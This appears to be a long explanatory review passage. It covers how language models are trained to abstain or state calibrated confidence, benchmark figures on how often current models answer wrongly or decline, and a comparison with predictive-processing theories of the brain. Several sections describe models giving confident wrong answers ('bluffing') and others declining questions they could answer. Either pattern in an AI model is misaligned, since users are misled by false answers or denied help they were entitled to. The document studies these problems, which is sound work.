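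The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of those paragraphs, so the model often lacked the evidence for an answer. They then tested it on new questions of the same kind and on six other datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other datasets | ECE on other datasets | AUROC on other datasets |
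|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error with little loss of accuracy, but a separate classifier did almost as well. RLCR had a larger advantage on the other datasets, where its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* reports that RLCR reduced calibration error by up to 90%, which matches the HotpotQA result. On the other datasets, the error fell by about half, and Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining error is often high.

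Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward itself. Prompting the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while RLCR without the analysis reached 0.09. For a version trained on mathematics, supervised training on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis before RLCR improved calibration further but lowered accuracy on other subjects to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR alone.

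Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) derived the RLCR reward in a different way in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They first put a random confidence threshold in each training prompt and based the penalty for wrong answers on it. The model's abstention rate hardly changed with the threshold, and it abstained too often even when errors carried no penalty. They then had the model state its confidence and calculated the reward it would earn if answers below a threshold were withheld, averaged over all possible thresholds. When all thresholds are equally likely, this average is exactly the RLCR formula.

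They trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics. On 100 very hard competition problems, its confidence had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.79 after reinforcement learning for correctness alone, and accuracy did not fall. Their first attempt had failed for much the same reason as the prompts in Moon's study, because the model had to connect a number in the prompt with its own chances of being right. The model avoids that step when it states its confidence and software compares it with the threshold.

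Wu and colleagues also tested the model on the factual questions of SimpleQA, and they describe calibration as a skill that transfers to new subjects. The AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70, so the model had learned something about ranking factual answers. But it answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly, and with a confidence cut-off of 50% it would still have shown wrong answers to at least 40% of all questions. That cut-off led to the right decision, showing a right answer or withholding a wrong one, on 54% of questions, while always abstaining would have been right on 94%.

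### Rewarding the decision to abstain

*TruthRL* directly trains a model to choose when to abstain, by scoring an abstention below a right answer but above a wrong one. It samples several responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When every answer in the group is wrong, abstentions score above average and become more common. They become rarer when most responses are right, because they then score below average. When wrong answers and abstentions both received a reward of −1, abstention almost disappeared during training.

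The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over four sets of factual questions. The model received retrieved documents with each question.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Same reward for errors and abstentions | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The TruthRL model gave 29 percentage points fewer wrong answers than the model with no incentive to abstain, but also 8 points fewer right ones. This is a net improvement if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good. Raising the reward for abstention from 0 to 0.5 made the tradeoff worse. On CRAG, the training dataset, wrong answers fell from 19.4% to 15.8%, but right answers fell by about 6 points.

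TruthRL transferred better than R-Tuning. After training only on factual questions, the TruthRL model solved 84.6% of the grade-school word problems and abstained on 2.7%. The difference may arise because reinforcement learning uses the model's current answers throughout training, whereas R-Tuning fixes its "I don't know" labels in advance. *TruthRL* found no improvement from adding such labels to its own reward, and similarly explains that they can't keep up with what the model learns during training.

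A smaller study had less success with this approach. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared reinforcement learning with filters on Qwen3 14B, using trivia questions for training. One filter used the model's own P(True), calibrated on 500 questions. Another used a "selector", a copy of the model trained on 8,000 examples to recognise right answers. They scored a right answer as 1 − t, a wrong one as −t and an abstention as 0, where t is the threshold, and averaged the results over thresholds of 65% and 85%.

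| Method | TriviaQA questions answered | Wrong among those answers | TriviaQA score | Natural Questions score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Calibrated P(True) filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | −0.031 |
| Best reinforcement-learning version | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | −0.023 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | −0.012 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

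The selector answered more trivia questions than the P(True) filter, with fewer errors. Most of the extra answers came at the 85% threshold, where the filter let through only two. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, every method did worse than always abstaining. The selector still ranked answers better than P(True) there, but Terven and colleagues had set its probabilities using trivia questions. Automatic grading may have made these results look worse than they were. In a partial check, 19 answers to Natural Questions that the grader had marked wrong were acceptable. With these corrected, the selector still scored slightly below zero, though the difference could have been due to chance.

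The results for reinforcement learning varied so much between training runs that Terven and colleagues could not tell which design was best. They point out one likely difficulty, which is that the penalty threshold affects training only when the model abstains in some of its sampled responses. If it answers in all of them, a higher threshold lowers every reward by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. Their training runs were short, so the study doesn't contradict the TruthRL results, but it does suggest that training a filter can be a faster alternative. The three selector runs took under 2 hours in total, and the twelve reinforcement-learning runs took nearly 24.

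### Learning the phrase without the judgement

A model could learn to say "I don't know" when a question looks difficult, without using any information about what it knows. Moon tested for this by training OLMo 3 7B to follow thresholds of 50% and 90%, using examples in which the model answered only when its calibrated P(True) was above the threshold.

The model didn't learn a general rule for when to abstain. It answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. Adding an unrelated line asking for a short reply raised the share it answered at a 75% threshold from 1% to more than 93%. The learned abstention therefore depended heavily on the exact wording of the prompt. After training on four thresholds instead of two, the model answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but the extra line still stopped it from abstaining.

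Moon also found that OLMo's choices were better than a simpler policy based on surface features of the questions, but no better than one based on how often other models got each question right. Training OLMo on another model's labels worked as well as training it on its own. Moon concludes that OLMo had learned which questions are generally difficult rather than which ones it could answer itself. This may not be true of every model. Qwen2.5 7B did slightly better with its own labels than with another model's, though Moon trained it only once.

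Abstaining based on how hard a question is for most models fails when a model's own knowledge is unusual, for example because developers have trained it on a company's internal documents. Such a model might decline questions it could answer because most other models can't answer them. A convincing test of trained abstention would therefore use new subjects, reworded prompts and comparisons with other models' knowledge.

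### Searching instead of abstaining

If the missing fact is written down somewhere, finding it is more helpful than saying "I don't know". *TruthRL* tested models with and without retrieved documents, so we can compare the effect of documents with the effect of training to abstain. The figures are averages over the same four sets of factual questions.

| Model | Without documents: right | Without documents: wrong | With documents: right | With documents: wrong |
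|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 32.1% | 53.1% | 37.7% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 44.4% | 18.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 22.7% | 61.4% | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TruthRL | 18.6% | 12.9% | 37.6% | 14.6% |

Giving the models documents increased the number of right answers for every model, most of all for those trained to abstain. But the Llama model that hadn't been trained to abstain did so less often when it had documents, and gave slightly more wrong answers. Training to abstain removed most of the wrong answers with or without documents, but could not supply missing facts. The two approaches therefore work best together, with the model searching first and abstaining if the search doesn't answer the question.

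Searching takes time and money, so a system may search only when its confidence is low. It will then skip the search when it is confidently wrong, which is when it most needs one. Retrieved documents can also be irrelevant or wrong, so the system has to check whether they support an answer. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* adapts abstention training to models that use retrieved documents, choosing the "I don't know" examples according to what the model can answer with those documents. Labels based on the model's memory alone would train it to abstain even when the documents contain the answer.

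## How often current models decline when they should

Most of the experiments on training models to abstain used open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. The companies that make the large commercial assistants reveal little about how they train abstention, but outside testers can count how often each model answers correctly, answers incorrectly or declines. The most extensive recent counts cover questions that have an answer the model may not know.

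### The AA-Omniscience test of unknown facts

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics. They work for Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. The topics fall into six fields: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. The models take the test without web search or other tools, and another language model grades each response as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. Artificial Analysis publishes three figures for each model:

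- **Accuracy** is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- **The index** is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100.
- **The hallucination rate** is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, which includes partial answers and abstentions.

The index therefore sets the correctness threshold at 50%, and a program that always abstained would score 0. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported at launch that all but three models scored below 0. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

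The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it leaves out the questions a model answers correctly. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the test, 57% according to Artificial Analysis, and a hallucination rate of 86%. That 86% applies only to the 43% of questions it didn't answer correctly, so it gave wrong answers to 37% of all questions. It abstained or gave a partial answer on the other 6%. Its index was about 20.

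When Claude Opus 4.7 didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one 36% of the time, while GPT-5.5 did so about six times in seven. This share is called the hallucination rate. A model with a rate of 36% needs an accuracy of only 41% to match GPT-5.5's index.

### Results on the current version

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed questions that most models had come to answer correctly, along with 600 it had already published, then added new questions and corrected ambiguous or faulty ones. It warns against comparing scores between versions directly, and a difference between them doesn't mean that a model got better or worse. Most models score lower on the new set because it is harder, but Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43 on the old set in September and 46 on the new one.

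Part of the new set is public. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average, which shows that the public questions are representative. Artificial Analysis made this comparison when it launched the set, so the results can't show whether developers will later train on the public questions.

On 1 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a net score (formerly called the index) of 54. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46. Fable had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon, which Google had released shortly before Carbon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, and Carbon had the second lowest, at 11%.

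These figures are enough to work out the share of questions each model declined. If A is accuracy and H the hallucination rate, both as fractions, the net score divided by 100 is A − H(1 − A). Solving for A gives

A = (net score ÷ 100 + H) ÷ (1 + H)

For Carbon this is 0.65 ÷ 1.11, or about 59%. Argon wasn't among the top three, so its net score was at most 46 and its accuracy at most about 48%. The table gives approximate shares of all questions, except in the last column.

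| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partial | Right, among full answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% at most | 2% | 50% at least | 96% at most |

Which of these models is best depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty is less than about half the reward for a right answer, Fable scores highest, because it gets the most questions right. At higher penalties, Carbon does better. Argon would overtake Carbon only if the penalty were at least four times the reward.

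Each model answers each question once. With 3,000 questions, chance could move Carbon's net score by about two points in either direction. Carbon's six-point lead over Opus 5.5 is therefore unlikely to be luck, but the two-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Fable could be.

### Press reports and developers' own claims

Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports a much lower rate for Carbon than the 11% on Artificial Analysis's own page. The 4.2% is probably Argon's rate. Voss describes it as the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, which could fit Argon, since it had the lowest rate and an accuracy of up to 48%. Alternatively, two measures may have been confused, since Carbon gave wrong answers to between 4% and 5% of all questions. Voss dates the figure to 7 November, so Artificial Analysis could also have revised its results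 in the intervening week, but the published 11% is better supported.

The same article reports that Grok 4.2 hallucinated on roughly 22% of all questions. But 22% was the hallucination rate of one version of Grok 4.20 in April, so that version must have answered a smaller share of all questions wrongly. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reports a 91% rate for Gemini 3 Flash and more accurately describes it as a tendency to bluff when the model doesn't know. Artificial Analysis listed this model's accuracy as 54% in March, so a 91% rate means it answered about 42% of all questions wrongly.

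Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, but Argon has a lower hallucination rate and fewer wrong answers. Carbon does have the best net score. The article takes that score, only 54, as a sign that the best models are far from reliable. Carbon has large gaps in its knowledge but rarely gives a wrong answer, and most of its 46 missing points come from questions it declined or answered only in part. Wrong answers account for about 9 of the missing points, since each one fails to earn a point and has another deducted.

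Google's self-reported claims rank its two models the other way round. According to Tom's Hardware, Google says Carbon makes fewer unsupported claims than Argon and will leave an action undone instead of fabricating a result. Both rankings could be right. A test of short factual questions measures what a model does when its memory fails, but a model can also make unsupported claims in a long answer based on documents, by adding to the correct information they contain.

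Developers also choose which comparisons to publish. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi accepts the finding in Google's safety report that Argon hallucinates less. But he objects that Google compares Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always scores better. A reduction in hallucinations relative to a chosen predecessor also doesn't measure how often the model will decline to answer, or how many right answers it withholds to avoid errors.

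### Earlier results and what changed between models

The next table covers the original 6,000-question version of the test, which has a longer record. The shares are calculated from the published accuracy and either the index or the hallucination rate.

| Model | Date of figures | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partial | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 |
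| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | 55% | 22% | 23% | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | March 2026 | 56% | 40% | 4% | 16 |

The two Gemini models differ almost entirely in how often they abstain. Artificial Analysis found nearly the same accuracy for both, but the newer model gave about 18 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and declined or partly answered about 19 more. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports the same change as a fall of 38 percentage points in the hallucination rate. If both models knew roughly the same facts, Google made the newer one withhold nearly half of the older one's errors while losing almost no right answers, which would require a good confidence signal. But the newer model may have known more and withheld some right answers, which would produce the same totals.

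In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* ranked GPT-6 Astra first with an index of 44, one point ahead of Fable 5.1. Astra wasn't among the three most accurate entries, the lowest of which had 65% accuracy, so it got at most about 21% of the questions wrong, compared with Fable's 24%. Astra ranked first because it made fewer errors, even though it gave fewer right answers.

More reasoning effort made little difference to these results. GPT-5.5 got 57% of the questions right at its highest setting and 56% at the next one down, and Astra's index was one point lower at its "xhigh" setting than at "high". This is unsurprising for a test of memory, because longer reasoning can't supply a fact that the model never learned. It could still help a model notice that it is unsure, but there is no sign of that in these small differences.

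Small changes between dates on the original version also mean little. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was 53% in November 2025 and 56% the following March. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the language model that grades the answers with one that agreed well with human judgment. It reported that most models moved by less than a point on its Intelligence Index, an average over many tests, but that average would hide a larger shift on any one test.

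### What a low hallucination rate can hide

MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the original test in September 2026, at 1%. Its name indicates about one billion parameters, and a model that small can store only a fraction of the facts that Fable or Astra can. Its low rate means it seldom gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one, but a program that declined every question would have a rate of zero, so the rate has to be read alongside accuracy.

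The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines 40. Its hallucination rate is 10 out of 50, or 20%. Its developers then teach it the answers to 30 of the questions it used to decline. It now gets 80 right, still gets 10 wrong and declines 10, so its rate is 10 out of 20, or 50%. The model makes the same number of errors, and a larger share of its answers are right.

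This has an odd consequence for the Intelligence Index, which gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. On the published figures, if Fable 5.1 replaced one of its abstentions with a right answer, its overall score would fall very slightly, because the effect of its higher hallucination rate would be larger than the gain in accuracy. The net score doesn't have this flaw, since a right answer always adds a point.

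Partial answers also lower the hallucination rate, because they count among the questions the model failed to answer correctly but not among its hallucinations. A model can therefore reduce its rate by giving incomplete answers, without ever abstaining. The grading categories don't separate abstention from refusal. If a model declines a health question for safety reasons, the grader can only label the response "not attempted". Artificial Analysis says that questions blocked by a provider have no material effect on scores, but that doesn't cover refusals by the model itself.

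The Claude entries are labeled "Default Fallback", and an earlier entry for Claude Fable 5 listed Opus 4.8 as the fallback. Some of the answers in these entries may therefore come from a second model with different knowledge and a different tendency to abstain.

An extremely low figure may be an error. In March 2026, the leaderboard gave Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude 4 Opus hallucination rates of 0%. When the leaderboard launched four months earlier, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate of any model, at 28%, so Claude 4.1 Opus's rate must have been higher. By April, neither Opus model was among the three lowest. Missing data is a more likely explanation for the 0% figures than a temporary change in how the models behaved.

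### Whether knowledge and willingness to abstain rise together

At five points over the past year, the most accurate model was not the one with the lowest hallucination rate. If knowing more also made models better at recognising what they don't know, the most accurate models should tend to have low hallucination rates. The table omits the two doubtful zeros from March, and its top row is for the new question set.

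| Date | Highest accuracy | Lowest hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Argon |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | MiniCPM5-1B |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Grok 4.20 |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude 4.5 Haiku |
| November 2025, at the launch | Grok 4 | Claude 4.5 Haiku |

Gemini 3 Pro came out just after AA-Omniscience launched and took the lead in accuracy, but its hallucination rate was 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The article also found that general ability was a poor guide to performance on the benchmark. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the broader Intelligence Index but badly on AA-Omniscience because they hallucinated so often, while the much older Llama 3.1 405B did well on AA-Omniscience.

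The leaders are the extremes, so they don't show how the two measures relate across all the models. Part of the conflict also comes from how Artificial Analysis defines the measures. Answering every question raises a model's accuracy because some guesses are right by luck, and a model that abstains whenever it is uncertain misses those correct answers. The most accurate model in any table is therefore likely to be one that guesses instead of abstaining.

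Individual models provide better evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained far more than its predecessor with no noticeable gain in knowledge, so a developer can change how often a model abstains without changing its knowledge. Carbon has a low hallucination rate and gives more correct answers than Argon, so high accuracy doesn't require frequent errors. A model's tendency to abstain seems to depend mainly on the developer's choices in post-training. Greater knowledge reduces the number of questions a model should decline, but doesn't by itself make the model decline those that remain.

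### Questions that have no answer

AA-Omniscience doesn't test false premises, missing details or questions nobody can answer. A model could do well on it by learning which names and topics it recalls poorly, and still answer a nonsensical question about a familiar subject.

Recent models often answer questions they should decline. The small models that Nguyen and colleagues examined favoured answering such questions about a quarter of the time, even though many came with a passage the model could check for the answer. The models that Sadi and colleagues tested answered about two-thirds of the questions whose main subject was missing, but they might have detected more of these gaps if they had reasoned first.

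Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on *AbstentionBench* in 2025 and found that training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where developers concentrate such training. Larger models did hardly better than smaller ones. Carefully written standing instructions made the models abstain more, but didn't remove the problem.

The incentive to guess may be part of the reason. A model trained on thousands of problems that all have solutions has also had little practice at noticing when a problem has none. But the result describes reasoning models from the first half of 2025. Developers have since had time to include unanswerable problems in training, and the fall in hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience shows that at least some have worked on abstention for factual questions.

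### Medical records, legal work and longer tasks

A doctor or lawyer who uses a model seldom needs one isolated fact. Artificial Analysis runs several tests that are closer to professional work and penalize false statements more strictly than an ordinary accuracy test does. In its test on long, fragmented medical records, an answer passes only if at least two of three language models judge it complete and free of claims that contradict the record. In its test of 120 legal tasks, one material hallucination reduces the whole document's score to zero.

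These rules discourage a model from adding invented details to an otherwise complete answer. They don't reward it for admitting that it can't complete the answer, because an incomplete answer also fails. A model that is unsure of one essential date in a patient's history loses nothing by guessing. The tests therefore measure whether models avoid false statements in tasks they can complete, but provide little evidence of whether they decline the ones they can't.

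Two other tests have the model produce reports, spreadsheets and similar documents from a set of files, and include a command for abandoning the task. Under the instructions, the model may use the command only when the task is truly impossible, for example because a required file is missing, and not "to escape difficulty". This is abstention for missing context, applied to a whole piece of work. It also requires a harder judgment than a factual question does, because the model has to distinguish a task that nobody could complete from one that it merely finds hard.

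The instructions also tell the model to make reasonable assumptions where it can and record them in its summary. This is often more useful than abandoning the task. For example, an accountant who gets a finished spreadsheet with one stated assumption can check that assumption and keep the rest. A good test of abstention in long tasks would therefore count unstated assumptions as well as abandoned tasks, as Sadi and colleagues did when they counted how often models named the subject they had assumed.

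## Prediction in theories of the brain

According to predictive processing, an influential theory in neuroscience, the brain works by predicting its input and correcting the errors. The philosopher Andy Clark sets out the view that brains are essentially prediction machines in *Whatever next?* (2013). If this is right, prediction alone can't separate a language model from a person, which is the contrast people usually intend when they call a model "just a next-token predictor".

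### Predictions, errors and precision

The theory describes the brain as a hierarchy. Each level predicts the activity of the level below and passes that prediction down. The lower level compares the prediction with its actual activity and passes up the difference, called the prediction error. The higher level then corrects its estimate and sends a new prediction. Over a longer time, the errors also change the connections between neurons, which improves later predictions.

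A 1999 computer model of the visual cortex used this scheme to explain why some neurons respond strongly to a short line but much less when the line extends beyond their small region of the image. The model learned from patches of five natural images, in which short lines are usually part of longer ones. Its higher level therefore predicted long lines well, which left little error, while an isolated short line left a large error. Of 32 error-carrying units, 28 behaved like the neurons in the visual cortex. Only 5 still did when the feedback carrying the predictions was switched off. The simulation shows that prediction errors could produce the effect, but not that they do so in a real brain.

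In this model, the higher level used the surrounding part of the image to predict what the lower level was registering at that moment, not what it would register later. The word "prediction" often has this meaning in the theory.

How much a prediction error should change an expectation depends on how reliable the signal is. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2017) contrasts an elephant directly in front of someone on a clear day with a vague shape in distant mist. The first signal is reliable and should override most expectations, while the second should change them only a little. The theory calls this reliability "precision" and defines it as one divided by the variance.

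Suppose the visual system's prior estimate of the distance to a parked car is 10 metres, with a variance of 4, and a new observation indicates 14 metres, with a variance of 1. The prediction error is 4 metres. The precision is 0.25 for the prior estimate and 1 for the observation, and the error counts in proportion to the observation's share of the total:

new estimate = 10 + 1/(1 + 0.25) × (14 − 10) = 13.2

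A less reliable observation of the same 14 metres moves the estimate less:

| Variance of the observation | Weight of the error | New estimate | New variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 13.2 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 12 | 2 |
| 36 | 0.1 | 10.4 | 3.6 |

Neurons could reach this estimate without calculating the formula directly. The observation pulls the estimate up and the prior pulls it down, each in proportion to its precision and its distance from the current estimate. At 13.2, the upward pull (1 × 0.8) equals the downward pull (0.25 × 3.2), so the estimate stops moving.

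Clark (2013), in *The many faces of precision*, compares precision weighting to turning up the volume on selected error-carrying neurons. He lists dopamine and acetylcholine among the chemicals that might do this, and identifies attention with the same mechanism. Different weights can lead to different perceptions of the same input. The Brains Blog's *Expecting Ourselves* gives the example of people seeing faces in clouds on demand, which the theory attributes to a lower weight on some sensory errors.

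The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle extends the idea from perception to the whole organism. An animal can survive only in a limited range of states, so it must avoid sensory input that would be very improbable for an animal of its kind, such as what a fish senses out of water. Friston calls this improbability surprise and measures it as the negative logarithm of the input's probability, the same formula as the log loss in pretraining. A brain can't calculate surprise directly, because that would require considering every possible cause of its input. It can calculate free energy, which is never lower than surprise, so reducing free energy limits surprise. The brain can do this by revising its estimates or by acting to make the input match its predictions. Researchers call the combined account of perception and action active inference.

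### Personal and subpersonal levels

In this theory, parts of the brain make "predictions", usually without the person being aware of them. These are not things the person thinks or says. Philosophers call processes like these subpersonal, and call believing, doubting and guessing personal, because the whole person does them. Daniel Dennett introduced the distinction in 1969.

Someone who looks at a cup in good light sees it without guessing that it is there, even if her visual system infers it. The visual system has to infer this because many different objects could cast the same image on the retina, and it narrows them down with assumptions, such as that light comes from above. But if someone asks what is in the cup and she answers "Coffee?" without being able to see inside, she is guessing.

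The two levels can also disagree. A person looking into the hollow back of a mask often sees a face that bulges outwards, and keeps seeing it after learning that the mask is hollow. Her visual system infers a normal face while she correctly believes that the mask is hollow, so its estimate can't be the same thing as her belief.

How the levels relate is an open question. Madary notes in a commentary on *Whatever next?* that Clark called it potentially the most important one for such theories. Even a complete account of the errors and weights in the visual system might not explain why the person has no doubt about the cup.

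### Precision and the feeling of knowing

Precision resembles confidence but differs from the confidence a person feels. Psychologists study felt confidence as part of metacognition, people's ability to monitor and judge their own thinking. One example is the feeling of knowing, the sense that one knows an answer one cannot recall.

The psychologist J. T. Hart introduced a test of this feeling in 1965. He asked people general-knowledge questions and, whenever they couldn't recall an answer, asked whether they felt they would recognise it. He then gave them the same questions in multiple-choice form. They chose the right option more often when they had reported the feeling, so it was informative about their memory.

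The feeling of knowing an answer can also come from a familiar question instead of a stored answer. Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter had people practise arithmetic problems, then kept the numbers but changed the operation, for example from multiplication to addition. People often decided quickly that they could recall the answer, although they had never seen that problem. In a similar error, a researcher's familiar name activated the "known answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku although the model did not have the answer.

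The brain would assign precisions to many signals at once, before it settled on what the person sees, whereas felt confidence applies to one answer or judgement and the person can report it. Precision and felt confidence can also move in opposite directions. In the parked-car example, the variance falls from 4 to 0.8 whether the observation is 14 metres or 40, because it depends only on the two original variances, but a person who expected 10 metres and saw 40 would probably feel less sure. Fuller versions of the theory account for this better, because unexpectedly large errors also lower the estimated precision. But someone who sees a face in a cloud still isn't confident that a face is there, so the weights that shape perception don't determine what the person believes.

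Felt confidence might draw on precision, much as Gemma 3's stated confidence draws partly on an assessment the network has already made. This link needs separate evidence, because a system can weight its inputs well and still report its confidence badly.

### Scott Alexander's comparison

Scott Alexander uses predictive processing to defend language models in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He argues that people who call a model "just" a next-token predictor confuse the process that shaped a system with what the system does. He compares people and models at four levels:

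| Level | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Outer process | Evolution favours survival and reproduction | Companies design models for profit |
| Main learning method | Predicting the next sense-datum | Predicting the next token |
| Result of learning | A model of the world, and ordinary reasoning | Probably a model of the world too |
| Underlying mechanism | Doughnut-shaped patterns in the activity of cells that track location | Spiral patterns that track position in a line of text |

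Evolution shaped the brain by favouring reproduction, but people don't think about reproduction when they do a sum. Alexander suggests that children learn addition partly because it correctly predicts what a teacher will say after "three plus three is". Someone who has learned to add just carries the one, without feeling that they are predicting anything. He argues that a model trained to predict the next token can likewise do arithmetic without working out which tokens usually appear together.

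His evidence comes from Anthropic's research on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The network represents the number of characters already in the line as a position on a spiral in a six-dimensional space, and rotates such spirals to compare quantities. So even literal next-token prediction can involve computation that the training objective doesn't specify.

This part of the argument is convincing, and it doesn't depend on how the brain learns. The circuits that recognise familiar names also support it, since the pretraining objective didn't specify them. By the same reasoning, we can't tell from a model's prediction objective whether it has a usable confidence signal.

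Alexander also claims that people are sense-data predictors in the way that AIs are token predictors. The claim holds only if predictive processing is broadly correct and its predictions resemble next-token predictions. He calls the resemblance "very close (not exact)" and accepts that some differences between the algorithms may matter. One difference is that the 1999 model predicted present activity from its surroundings, while a chat model predicts what comes next. He leaves the differences between tokens and sense-data for later writing.

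### Acting on the input and learning during use

Some leading predictive-processing theorists consider the remaining differences fundamental. In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr, Clark, Friston and colleagues accept that brains and generative AI both build models that can generate their input. But an animal's model must also predict and control how the animal's own actions will change that input. A person unsure whether a cup is full can lift it and check the guess against its weight. According to *Shared worlds, shared minds*, almost every sensation follows an action, such as an eye movement.

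During pretraining, by contrast, a network can't choose what to read next or run an experiment to find out which of two claims is true. Pezzulo and colleagues call its learning passive and argue that testing a model through action is essential to genuine understanding. It is less clear whether understanding requires action. People also learn much of what they know about distant places and past events from text, although they bring experience of acting in the world to their reading.

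In *Bridging Predictive Minds*, Kulveit takes a middle position, concluding that language models fit active inference except that they lack a tight feedback loop between acting and perceiving the effects. That describes a base model well, but assistants have part of the loop, since reinforcement learning trains them on their own responses. A model that writes a program, runs it and reads the error message also observes a consequence of its action. But it still lacks an animal's stake in the outcome, since its survival doesn't depend on keeping a body fed and warm.

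Training also usually ends before people use the model. According to predictive processing, perceiving, acting and learning all continue throughout life. A deployed model's weights normally stay fixed, while new text in the conversation changes its probabilities. This resembles how perception quickly revises an estimate, but without the slower changes to connections. If a user corrects a wrong birthday, the correction can affect the rest of the conversation, but the next conversation starts without it unless the software has stored it.

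When a language model writes an answer, it has no independent next token to compare with its prediction. A listener who expects to hear "Sydney" named as the capital of Australia receives an error signal on hearing "Canberra". If a model samples "Sydney", the word becomes part of its context. The model may still detect the mistake through its other knowledge or by searching, but sampling the word gives it no error signal.

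### Whether listeners predict the next word

Language should offer the closest comparison, because listeners, like language models, may be predicting words. People read predictable words faster, and their brain responses to a word vary with its predictability. Speakers also take turns in conversation with almost no gap, which suggests that they anticipate how the other person's sentence will end. But a predictable word might be easier to process only because it fits the context once the person has heard or read it. The stronger claim, called pre-activation, is that the brain represents features of a word before the word arrives.

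In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (2022), Goldstein and colleagues looked for signs that the brain predicts upcoming words. They studied people who listened to a podcast with electrodes on the surface of their brains. They represented each word's meaning as a list of numbers, which they used to predict the activity at 160 electrodes. These predictions of brain activity were better than chance up to 800 milliseconds before the word began. In a separate test, people could often guess the podcast's upcoming words.

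Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, repeated the analysis on recordings from the same podcast and on magnetic brain recordings of people who listened to about ten hours of stories. They also found a signal before the word, even after removing the statistical influence of the eight previous words.

They then tested whether this early signal matched the brain's response to the word itself. They fitted a formula to activity about 300 milliseconds after the word began, when the response was strongest, and applied it to earlier activity. The formula worked only in a narrow window just before the word, which could account for at most about 400 milliseconds of the early signal. Most of that signal was therefore not an early version of the response to the word.

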